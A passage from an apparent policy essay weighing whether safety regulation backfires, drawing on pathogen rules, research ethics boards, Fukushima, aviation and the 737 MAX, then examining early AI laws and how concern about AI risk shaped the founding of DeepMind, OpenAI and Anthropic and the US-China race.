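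The evidence on how the rules affected work with foreign partners is mixed. After 2002, American scientists wrote more papers on Ebola with colleagues abroad. They wrote fewer on anthrax, but only in research that did not need live, virulent bacteria, where the rules applied least directly. Some researchers may have avoided anthrax altogether because they feared breaking the law by accident. Hensley told Grant that her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, partly because other countries had copied the American rules.

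Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, though they filed 727 reports of lost or escaped agents. They shipped agents 3,412 times in those years and lost one consignment, a fungus that the FBI believes a shipping company destroyed. This record is encouraging, but thefts were probably rare before the rules too, so it doesn't show how many the rules prevented. The rules would at least have stopped Harris from ordering by post. They might not have stopped the anthrax letters, because investigators concluded that the spores came from a federal laboratory, where someone with permission could have taken them. A person with some training can also collect many select agents from nature. Even so, 93.4 percent of the researchers in a later survey thought that the government should regulate these agents.

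The evidence therefore supports the first half of the critics' argument, that safety rules can take a lot of money and time from protective research. It does not establish that Americans became more vulnerable. The attacks that led to the rules also led to extra funding, which more than replaced the lost output. An AI law that came with no new money for safety research would not offset its losses in this way.

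The select-agent rules improved, but slowly, which also gives a rough idea of how quickly a safety checklist changes. The law requires officials to review the list at least every two years. They added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in 2005, but the SARS virus only in 2013, ten years after its worldwide outbreak. For years they applied the same controls to every agent, however dangerous it was, until a presidential order in 2010 led them to single out 13 for stricter treatment.

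### Research ethics boards

In most countries, researchers need permission from an ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) before testing a treatment on people. Some critics believe these boards cause thousands of deaths for every one they prevent.

The best-known estimate comes from Whitney and Schneider, who studied a large trial of treatments for heart attacks called ISIS-2. American hospitals recruited patients more slowly than British ones, and Whitney and Schneider attributed this to the American requirement for fully informed consent. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation:

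19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months' delay × 75% uptake ≈ 6,600 lives

The published total is 6,538, which differs slightly from the product because the percentage was rounded. Other estimates for the same trial range from 3,600 to 10,000, according to City Journal's *unblocking medical breakthroughs*, an opinion piece in favor of Congress reforming the boards.

Hunter has three objections. Doctors ought to ask patients for consent whether or not a regulator makes them, so it is wrong to blame regulation for all of that delay. ISIS-2 also tested treatments that turned out to work very well, whereas delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Finally, researchers work on other projects while they wait for permission, so the total amount of research hardly falls.

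His point about consent is convincing and applies to AI. If a law makes a company run a test that any careful company would have run, the delay comes from being careful. His point about idle researchers is weaker. If every trial waits 77 days for approval, the average in New South Wales in 2012, researchers may still finish as many trials a year, but each successful treatment could reach patients up to 77 days later. At ISIS-2's rate, a 77-day delay would lead to about 2,100 deaths for a treatment as good as the one in that trial, though very few treatments are that good.

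In *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*, Barnett, Campbell and colleagues (2016) recorded what two of their own Australian studies spent on getting approvals. A study of hand hygiene in 50 hospitals spent about 348,000 Australian dollars, or 38 percent of its budget. A trial of hospital cleaning in 11 hospitals spent about 25,000, or 2 percent. Repeated applications took up 75 percent of the time in the first study and 90 percent in the second. One board asked for 30 paper copies of an application, more than 7,000 pages in all, although it knew another board had already approved the study.

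Both studies come from one team that was critical of the approval process, and the larger figure was estimated afterwards. Still, the gap between 38 and 2 percent shows how much the cost depends on the details of the system, such as how many boards must approve the same project. Barnett and colleagues also point out that a board can be blamed if a study goes wrong but loses nothing when researchers spend time meeting its requirements, so it has an incentive to ask for more paperwork. An AI agency that issued approvals would have the same incentive.

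Nobody has measured the benefit of review boards well enough to compare it with these drawbacks. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that the two responsible federal agencies had never assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because no validated measure exists. Together, the agencies carry out fewer than 140 routine inspections a year, for about 2,300 boards. In 1996, GAO had concluded that oversight seemed to have made serious abuses less likely, but that there was little direct data on this.

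The boards therefore support 1a3orn's claim that safety rules can take up a great deal of effort on things that protect no one. They are a less useful guide to extinction risk, because delaying a medical trial deprives patients of a treatment, while delaying a powerful AI model may deprive people of its benefits but also postpones its dangers. The medical comparison fits best when a rule delays safety research itself, such as Barbara and Brian's experiment.

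### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Over the next 14 months the country's other reactors also stopped, and power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38 percent in some regions, and people used less heating.

*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates how many people died because electricity prices rose. Prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power, so the paper compares regions with large and small increases. It finds that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths during very cold weather between 2011 and 2014. The data covered only 21 cities, with 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total was probably higher. The Japanese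 government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident, although the evacuation killed many more people.

This is the best evidence here that a safety measure can kill people. Whether the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented also depends on how likely another accident was. If the reactors had a 1 percent chance of an accident in those years, the accident would have had to kill about 128,000 people for the shutdown to prevent, on average, as many deaths as it is estimated to have caused in the 21 cities alone. Few people would expect a reactor accident to be that deadly, so the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

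Closing reactors after Fukushima did harm in both Japan and Germany. In Japan the harm came from cold homes, and in Germany it came mostly from burning coal in place of nuclear power. In an early estimate, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha put the deaths from the extra air pollution in Germany at about 1,100 a year.

The deaths in Japan resemble the lost lives that Matthew Barnett and Bostrom count against an AI pause. Such deaths are a serious harm but not a backfire. The German case is closer to a backfire, because a dirtier way of making electricity replaced a cleaner one. An AI restriction would be similar if it replaced careful developers with careless ones. When a power station closes, customers immediately need electricity from another source, but a limit on training leaves them with the models they already have, so the pressure to find a replacement should be weaker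 at first.

### Environmental review in the United States

1a3orn's complaint about favours to oil and gas concerns NEPA, a law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it.

The complaint has a factual basis. In 2005 Congress exempted several kinds of oil and gas drilling on federal land from detailed review, including new wells at sites where a company had drilled within the previous five years. Federal auditors later found that officials had used these exemptions for about 6,100 of 22,000 drilling permits between 2006 and 2008. Geothermal companies drill similar wells but did not get comparable relief for exploration until 2024.

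Opponents of a project can also use the law to delay it in court. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University examined 355 large energy and transport projects that had completed a full environmental study between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects and about half of the pipelines. But the law professor David Adelman found that fewer than 5 percent of wind and solar projects needed a full study, mostly because developers build on private land.

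The drilling exemptions are good evidence for Barbara's suspicion that established industries get rules that suit them. But Congress created the exemptions, so a better-run agency would not have prevented them. Showing that NEPA has damaged the environment overall is much harder, because a full account would include the highways, dams and drilling sites that the law stopped or improved, and there is no agreed way to count those. The bias may mean only that the law does less good than it could.

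### Aviation

Flying has become much safer under strict regulation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight, from accidents or attacks, fell from about 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of 39, roughly halving every decade.

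Regulators can't take credit for all of this. Jet engines, radar and weather forecasts improved, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and frighten passengers away. No country has run a modern airline industry without safety rules, so there is also no control group. Passengers face a far higher risk in countries with weak oversight, but these are mostly poor countries, which also have older equipment and fewer well-equipped airports.

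Individual rules provide better evidence than the overall trend. In the early 1970s, crews regularly flew working aircraft into mountains or the ground because they did not know how low they were. Don Bateman, an engineer at a private company, developed a device that warned them, and a few airlines bought it. After a crash near Washington killed 92 people in 1974, the US government required the device on all large airliners, including those of airlines that had not bought it, and such crashes became much rarer. Regulators could require it because they knew what caused the accidents and had a remedy, whereas AI regulators do not yet have a remedy for a model that hides its intentions.

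In 1978 the US Congress stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept the safety rules. Airlines competed much harder and some went bankrupt, but flying continued to get safer. Strong competition does not have to reduce safety if every competitor has to meet the same standard. However, airlines could learn from each accident, and AI developers may not be able to.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how companies can get around such a system. To compete with a more efficient Airbus, Boeing fitted larger engines to a design that regulators had first approved in 1967. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically, relying on one sensor at a time. Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators had required simulator training for pilots moving to the new version. The company played down the software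 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the pilots' manual did not mention it. False sensor readings then led to crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia that killed 346 people.

This supports the prediction in *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* that companies will present new products as old ones. The rules also created some of the danger by rewarding Boeing for making a changed aircraft feel like its predecessor. But even without rules, airlines would have wanted to save on training, and Boeing would have wanted to sell to them. Regulators also grounded the aircraft worldwide within days of the second crash, and US regulators kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Even in the years of the crashes, flying was far safer than it had been a generation before. The post concedes that in the fields governments already regulate badly,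 a free-for-all would probably be worse.

### What the first AI laws require

The first laws on advanced AI are much lighter than the rules for pathogens or aircraft. Which models they cover depends mainly on the number of calculations used in training. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with extra duties for the largest models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only frontier developers. Illinois has followed with SB 315.

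| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main threshold | About 10²³ calculations, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | Similar to California's |
| Main duties | Document the model, publish a summary of its training data and respect copyright. Above 10²⁵, also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents and protect whistleblowers | Publish safety protocols and report incidents to a new state office |
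| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU, California and New York laws require developers of frontier models to document, test or disclose, and officials can punish developers afterwards. None of the laws requires a government's permission to launch a model or a licence to train one, and none rations computing power. Most of 1a3orn's stories begin with one of those three powers, so these laws are a poor test of the stories, and good results so far would be weak evidence of how a stricter law would turn out.

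The laws also put their main duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. In the game-theory models, safety fell when a weak rule applied only to the specialists who adapt such AI models. The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but it also regulates the developers.

### Whether the predicted harms have appeared

There is no good evidence yet on whether these laws have diverted safety staff, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of what safety teams did before and after any of them. The available compliance figures are mostly cost forecasts for high-risk products, not frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which worked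 on the Commission's estimates, calculated that a company without a quality management system might spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. These sums would be negligible for a large AI company but might matter to a small one.

Safety teams should have little extra work where the law requires what they were already doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before California required them. More paperwork would still take up some of the safety teams' time, as it did in the pathogen laboratories. With little effort, a company could help show how much work the law adds by recording how many hours its safety researchers spend on legal requirements, as Barnett and colleagues did for their cleaning trial.

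The fear that laws will favour incumbents has some support from European privacy law, though not yet from AI laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology suppliers they used, such as advertisers. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and the market had become 17 percent more concentrated. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google, and drop the small ones. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers they used had recovered.

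To avoid this, the American AI laws exempt small companies. Under SB 53, a start-up that earned less than $500 million the year before is exempt from most of the duties, even if it trains an enormous model. This protects competition but reduces safety somewhat, because a small company with enough investment can build a dangerous model before it earns much money. The EU's threshold for extra duties has no such exemption.

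Companies have withheld some products from Europe, but mostly because of laws other than the EU's AI Act. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for handling images and text there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was that it was unclear whether privacy law allowed it to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. In 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

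The displacement that matters for extinction risk is research moving to a less careful country, and none of these cases shows that. Meta kept building its models in the United States and withheld some of them from European customers. California is a better test of whether regulation drives developers away, because Europe had few frontier developers to lose. California's largest AI companies have stayed, which is unsurprising because SB 53 requires little of them and would still apply to a company that moved to Texas but continued to serve Californians.

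Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Italians' use of tools that disguise a computer's location rose over the same period. People got around the block quickly, but secretly moving a large training run to another country would be far harder than regaining access to an existing product.

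Open models have not disappeared either. The EU exempts their developers from some of the paperwork unless the model is above the 10²⁵ threshold, and OpenAI released two open models three days after the EU's duties began. The closest case to a loss is Meta, whose licences for several image-reading models bar people and companies based in the EU from using them. European researchers have therefore lost the right to work directly with some capable open models, a small version of what happens to safety research in 1a3orn's last story. Privacy law again seems to have been the main reason for Meta's restriction.

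Developers could also react by staying just below a threshold. If many did, unusually many models would be trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ calculations, and unusually few with slightly more. There is no clear sign of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. Any such pattern would be hard to interpret, because most companies do not publish how much computation they use, and some have shifted effort from pretraining to other methods for commercial reasons.

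Whether the 737 MAX problem recurs in AI depends on how a law treats updated models. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer makes the first judgement about what is substantial, so it has some reason to call a large change a small one. The EU's guidance leaves less room for this because it treats later training by the same developer as part of the original model's life, so the duty to assess risks continues through every update. AI companies also have much less to gain from evasion than Boeing did, since disguising a new model under SB 53 avoids a report rather than an expensive approval.

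## Whether concern about AI risk helped start the race to build it

The new AI laws put most of their duties on a handful of companies. Three of the most important, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, began with the help of people who thought advanced AI might be catastrophic. Some critics conclude that worry about AI helped create the race that safety advocates now want to slow down.

In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind raise money and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a fierce critic, but the records support what he said about DeepMind and OpenAI.

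The critics claim a chain of cause and effect, and some links are much better supported than others. In the table, a link is documented if records or statements by the people involved show it, plausible if the evidence points to it but allows another explanation, and speculative if it depends mostly on guesses about what would otherwise have happened.

| Link | Grade |
|---|---|
| People worried about AI helped DeepMind to get its first money | Documented |
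| Fear of Google and DeepMind led to OpenAI | Documented |
| Disagreement with OpenAI over safety led to Anthropic | Documented, though there were other motives |
| The new companies made competition more intense | Documented for OpenAI, plausible for Anthropic |
| Capable language models arrived sooner as a result | Plausible |
| Their earlier arrival made extinction more likely | Speculative |
| Talk of a race with China made governments race | Plausible for such talk in general, speculative for any one essay |

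### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, which most researchers then considered a fantasy. Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligence in his doctoral thesis, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that he considered AI the number one risk for the century.

In August 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at a conference in San Francisco organised by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, an investor who also gave money to MIRI, and Thiel became DeepMind's first major backer. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped create Skype, also invested. He had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky. Elon Musk bought a stake too, and said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI, not to make money.

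A worried investor can argue for caution from inside a company, and may take the place of someone who would not. But this works only while the investor has influence. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the early shareholders lost whatever influence their shares had given them.

The money may still have made little difference in the long run. Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was young, and he would have kept looking for backers. In 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies began competing to hire people with DeepMind's skills. Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind. If Thiel and Tallinn had said no, Hassabis might have had to wait a few years, but he would probably have found funding eventually.

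### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Musk told a court in 2026 that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life (Fortune, 2026). He had an incentive to describe OpenAI's origin this way, since he was suing it for abandoning its charitable purpose.

Emails from 2015 are better evidence, because their writers were not preparing for a trial. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", and in June he added that safety should be a first-class requirement. OpenAI has published an email from that November in which Altman planned bylaws requiring the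 board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Altman argued from the premises that someone will build advanced AI whatever happens and that it matters who does so first. He did not consider how Google would react to a new competitor. Months later, on the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, he told Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. He proposed paying each of them $100,000 to $200,000 more a year, and soon afterwards OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000.

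Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or lose. The Tech Emails Files, a collection of documents from technology lawsuits, includes a message in which colleagues told Musk they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". These emails show people competing harder because they were afraid, as the critics allege.

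In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court records also warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly was dangerous and might increase the risk to the world. The message linked to an essay by Scott Alexander that made the same case. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. They answered the objection to openness but did not discuss whether a second well-funded laboratory would make everyone move faster.

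Concerned philanthropists then helped fund OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that regarded advanced AI as a major danger, gave it $30 million over three years and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. But OpenAI needed far more than donors would give. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports evidence that Musk agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm to attract large investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

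The lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. In May 2026 an advisory jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jurors never reached his claim that Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned the founding mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, and his antitrust claims went into a second phase. The judge appointed a mediator in July, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (in Chinese).

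The exhibits are more useful than the verdict for judging how much Musk's fears mattered. Fortune (2026) quotes an exchange in which Altman told Musk that OpenAI would not have happened without him. Musk apologised for being hurtful but said that "the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman was trying to placate an angry former partner, so his remark is not a careful historical judgement, but it fits the emails, in which Musk promised to cover whatever part of the $1 billion others did not provide.

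### Anthropic and the charge of accelerationism

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led the first investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also invested. The journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI, attributes the split partly to disagreement over safety. She also thinks Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed and that he and others had come to distrust Altman. One person who left told her that they were "on a clock", because the cost of training a leading model kept rising and would soon be too high for them to compete.

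A critic within the AI safety community has accused Amodei and his closest colleagues of acting as "moderate accelerationists", first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The charge cites three pieces of work:

- **Training from human feedback.** Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published the method, RLHF, in 2017. It began as alignment research, but it also made language models easier to sell.
- **Scaling laws.** In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and colleagues showed that language models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters. The finding told rivals and investors that a bigger budget would reliably buy a better model.
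- **GPT-3.** Hao reports that some OpenAI researchers wanted to increase the size of models gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. His team then published a paper about the result.

Nobody seriously disputes that Amodei's group did this work, but people disagree about whether it was a mistake. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values, so that they could give it feedback. He also thought a large lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before releasing them.

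That second reason depended on OpenAI being willing to wait, because a lead gives safety researchers time only if they, or someone who agrees with them, can decide to use the lead for safety. In June 2020, soon after announcing GPT-3, OpenAI began offering outside developers access to the model. Amodei had not intended such a quick release, and he reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

Anthropic had more control over its own releases, but not over how rivals reacted. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back for safety research. In November 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's unreleased chatbot sped up the race. The account relies on unnamed insiders, and OpenAI was already working on chatbots, so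 it is hard to tell how much sooner ChatGPT came out because of the rumours. By April 2023 Anthropic was asking investors for $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as any then available.

Defenders of the early work at OpenAI also argued that it reduced the compute overhang. Christiano later wrote that this effect seemed real, and guessed that it was worth more than all the extra direct safety work the community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. The critic replies that buying more chips leads Nvidia to make more chips. OpenAI may therefore have used up one stock of computing power and caused manufacturers to build a larger one.

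The critic describes his own account as one-sided. He also believes that no method can keep a fully autonomous, self-improving AI under control. On that view, Anthropic's alignment research was worth almost nothing and does little to offset the speed-up. Someone who thinks alignment can be solved has to weigh the research against the speed-up, and could accept every fact in the charge but reject its conclusion.

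### The case for worried people at the frontier

Amodei's defence is that a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety measures so as not to look worse. Whether this defence holds depends on how the companies later behaved. A commenter who argued with the critic offered a defence that depends less on imitation. The commenter conceded that releasing GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI with no direct safety benefit, but thought this mattered less than who leads the field. The commenter argued that if everyone who worried about AI had stayed away, companies that didn't care about the risk would have built the same systems somewhat later, with more powerful chips and nobody at the frontier working on alignment.

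This argument is more persuasive as advice to an engineer today than as a defence of the founders. One more employee at a large company hardly changes how fast AI develops, but might change how the company tests a model. Founding a company, or persuading one to build a model ten times larger than any rival's, can change the speed of the whole field.

The founders also took it for granted that a competitor would build advanced AI. Altman assumed this of Google in 2015, and Amodei's group assumed it of OpenAI in 2020. But people worried about AI risk had helped fund DeepMind before Google bought it, and fear of DeepMind had led to the founding of OpenAI. By 2021, "someone else will do it anyway" was partly true because earlier founders had believed it. The pattern continued in March 2023, when Musk both signed the open letter calling for a pause and set up his own AI company, xAI.

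Critics tend to leave out that a warning from the people building a technology is harder to dismiss than one from outsiders. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If Google, Microsoft and Meta had led the field without them, AI might have advanced more slowly, but officials might also have taken much less interest in the danger. Tallinn seems to have felt this conflict himself. After investing in Anthropic, he said that a safety-focused company was good to have but that it was also proliferation.

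### How soon others would have built large language models

The strongest evidence that OpenAI made a large difference is how slowly its rivals moved. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power and train one giant model. According to Hao, Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project without first explaining what the product would be. She concludes that Silicon Valley companies would not have spent that much either. The critic of Anthropic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

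However, other companies had been building larger language models before GPT-3. The table gives the size of some of the main ones.

| Date announced | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 0.1 billion |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
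| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | 137 billion |

All of these models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Google prepared about 750 gigabytes of web text for T5, compared with about 40 for GPT-2, so OpenAI was not the only company training on large amounts of text.

Excluding OpenAI's models, the largest model in the table grew about fiftyfold in the 16 months between BERT and Turing-NLG, doubling roughly every 2.8 months. At that rate, another company would have reached the size of GPT-3 in about December 2020, seven months after OpenAI did. That estimate is probably too early. Nvidia based its model partly on GPT-2, and Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor, so neither company's model is good evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. Each doubling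 also cost more than the last, and a company that didn't believe in scaling might have stopped.

A company could also have a large model without releasing a popular product. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, and chose not to release it to the general public. But two of its creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, grew frustrated with Google's caution and left to start Character.AI. They opened their own chatbot to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. Their chatbot never alarmed Google as ChatGPT did, partly because people used it mainly to talk to imaginary characters, but its release shows that a cautious employer could not hold the technology back for long.

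Without OpenAI, AI development would have been delayed by perhaps six months to a few years. The lower end is more likely for the technology itself, and the upper end for the enormous investment that followed ChatGPT. Without DeepMind as well, language models would probably have been delayed only a little more, because Google's other researchers had done more to develop them, but AI in other areas might also have been delayed.

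It is much harder to say whether those months or years changed the chance of extinction. As in Gan's model, extra time would have helped only if researchers had used it to learn about safety. Few people worked on alignment before 2020, and Belrose doubts that their work achieved much. Two more years of that kind of research might have been worth less than two years of research on today's models. But bringing ChatGPT forward brought forward everything that depended on it, including the most dangerous systems, and governments may have lost time they needed to prepare. Without a way to compare these effects, there is no good basis for saying whether the founders raised or lowered the chance of extinction.

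### Talk of a race between nations

People worried about AI may also have encouraged governments to race. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him that spring.

He argued that better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms were together increasing the effective computing power behind the leading models about tenfold a year. He thought it strikingly plausible that, if this continued, AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run huge numbers of automated researchers and compress a decade of progress into about a year. Whoever had the resulting superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage.

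Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies had to build superintelligence before China. He wanted AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028. He thought a lead would also help safety, because alignment was unsolved and only a country comfortably ahead could slow down at the most dangerous moment. The weakness in this argument is that China's leaders can read it too. If they believe that second place means permanent military inferiority, they will try to close the gap, and the lead may disappear.

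The essay reached politically connected people. Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly in September 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The recommendation closely resembles an idea in the essay, but the commission did not necessarily get it from Aschenbrenner. Comparisons with the Manhattan Project were common, and Altman had made one in 2015.

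Much of the policy was also older than the essay. In 2021, an official commission chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, called for the US to win the competition, and in October 2022 the government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but it leaves building the most advanced AI to private companies, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expected. Nobody has produced a record of an official who changed course because of the essay. Aschenbrenner did persuade investors, and he started a fund that stood to profit from the growth he had forecast.

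Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of Guest's co-authors, has studied this kind of rhetoric for longer than most. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave distinguished between the dangers of talking about a race, of having one and of somebody winning it. Talk alone can do harm, because a government that thinks it is in a race will be less willing to cooperate or to accept safety rules that slow it down. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims about such a race could help bring it about.

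The prophecy would fulfil itself in steps. American officials would hear that China is racing, spend more on AI and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials would take this as evidence that the United States wants to dominate AI, and start their own programme in response. American officials would then cite that programme as proof that they were right. Something similar happened in the Cold War. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead. His government then built many more missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own forces over the following decade.

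The Chinese government had already announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, though the plan covered the whole field and did not single out superintelligence. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, openly aim to build AGI, but DeepSeek grew out of a private investment fund, not a state programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh could therefore be right about the Chinese government and still underestimate how fast Chinese companies would move without encouragement.

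The predicted reaction might show up in China's spending on chips. Its main state investment fund for the chip industry raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024, after the American export controls. The second phase was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The faster growth is consistent with a response to the United States, but the fund was already growing quickly before the controls, and inflation and the rising cost of chip factories could account for some of the difference. The third phase also followed an actual restriction on trade, so it is weak evidence of what the rhetoric would have done by itself.

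## How AI companies' structures, commitments and tests have affected safety work

The LessWrong comment that gave meta-alignment its present meaning listed AI companies' internal policies as one of three things that could work against alignment. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped their companies' policies would help alignment. Each company chose an unusual legal structure so that profit alone would not decide what it did with a dangerous system, and Anthropic also published rules for when it would stop.

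### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, capped investors' returns (at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones) and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity, so they had the formal power to hold back a product or dismiss the chief executive even if every investor objected.

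In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire anyone who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had financial as well as personal reasons to want him back. The board could not make the staff stay, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

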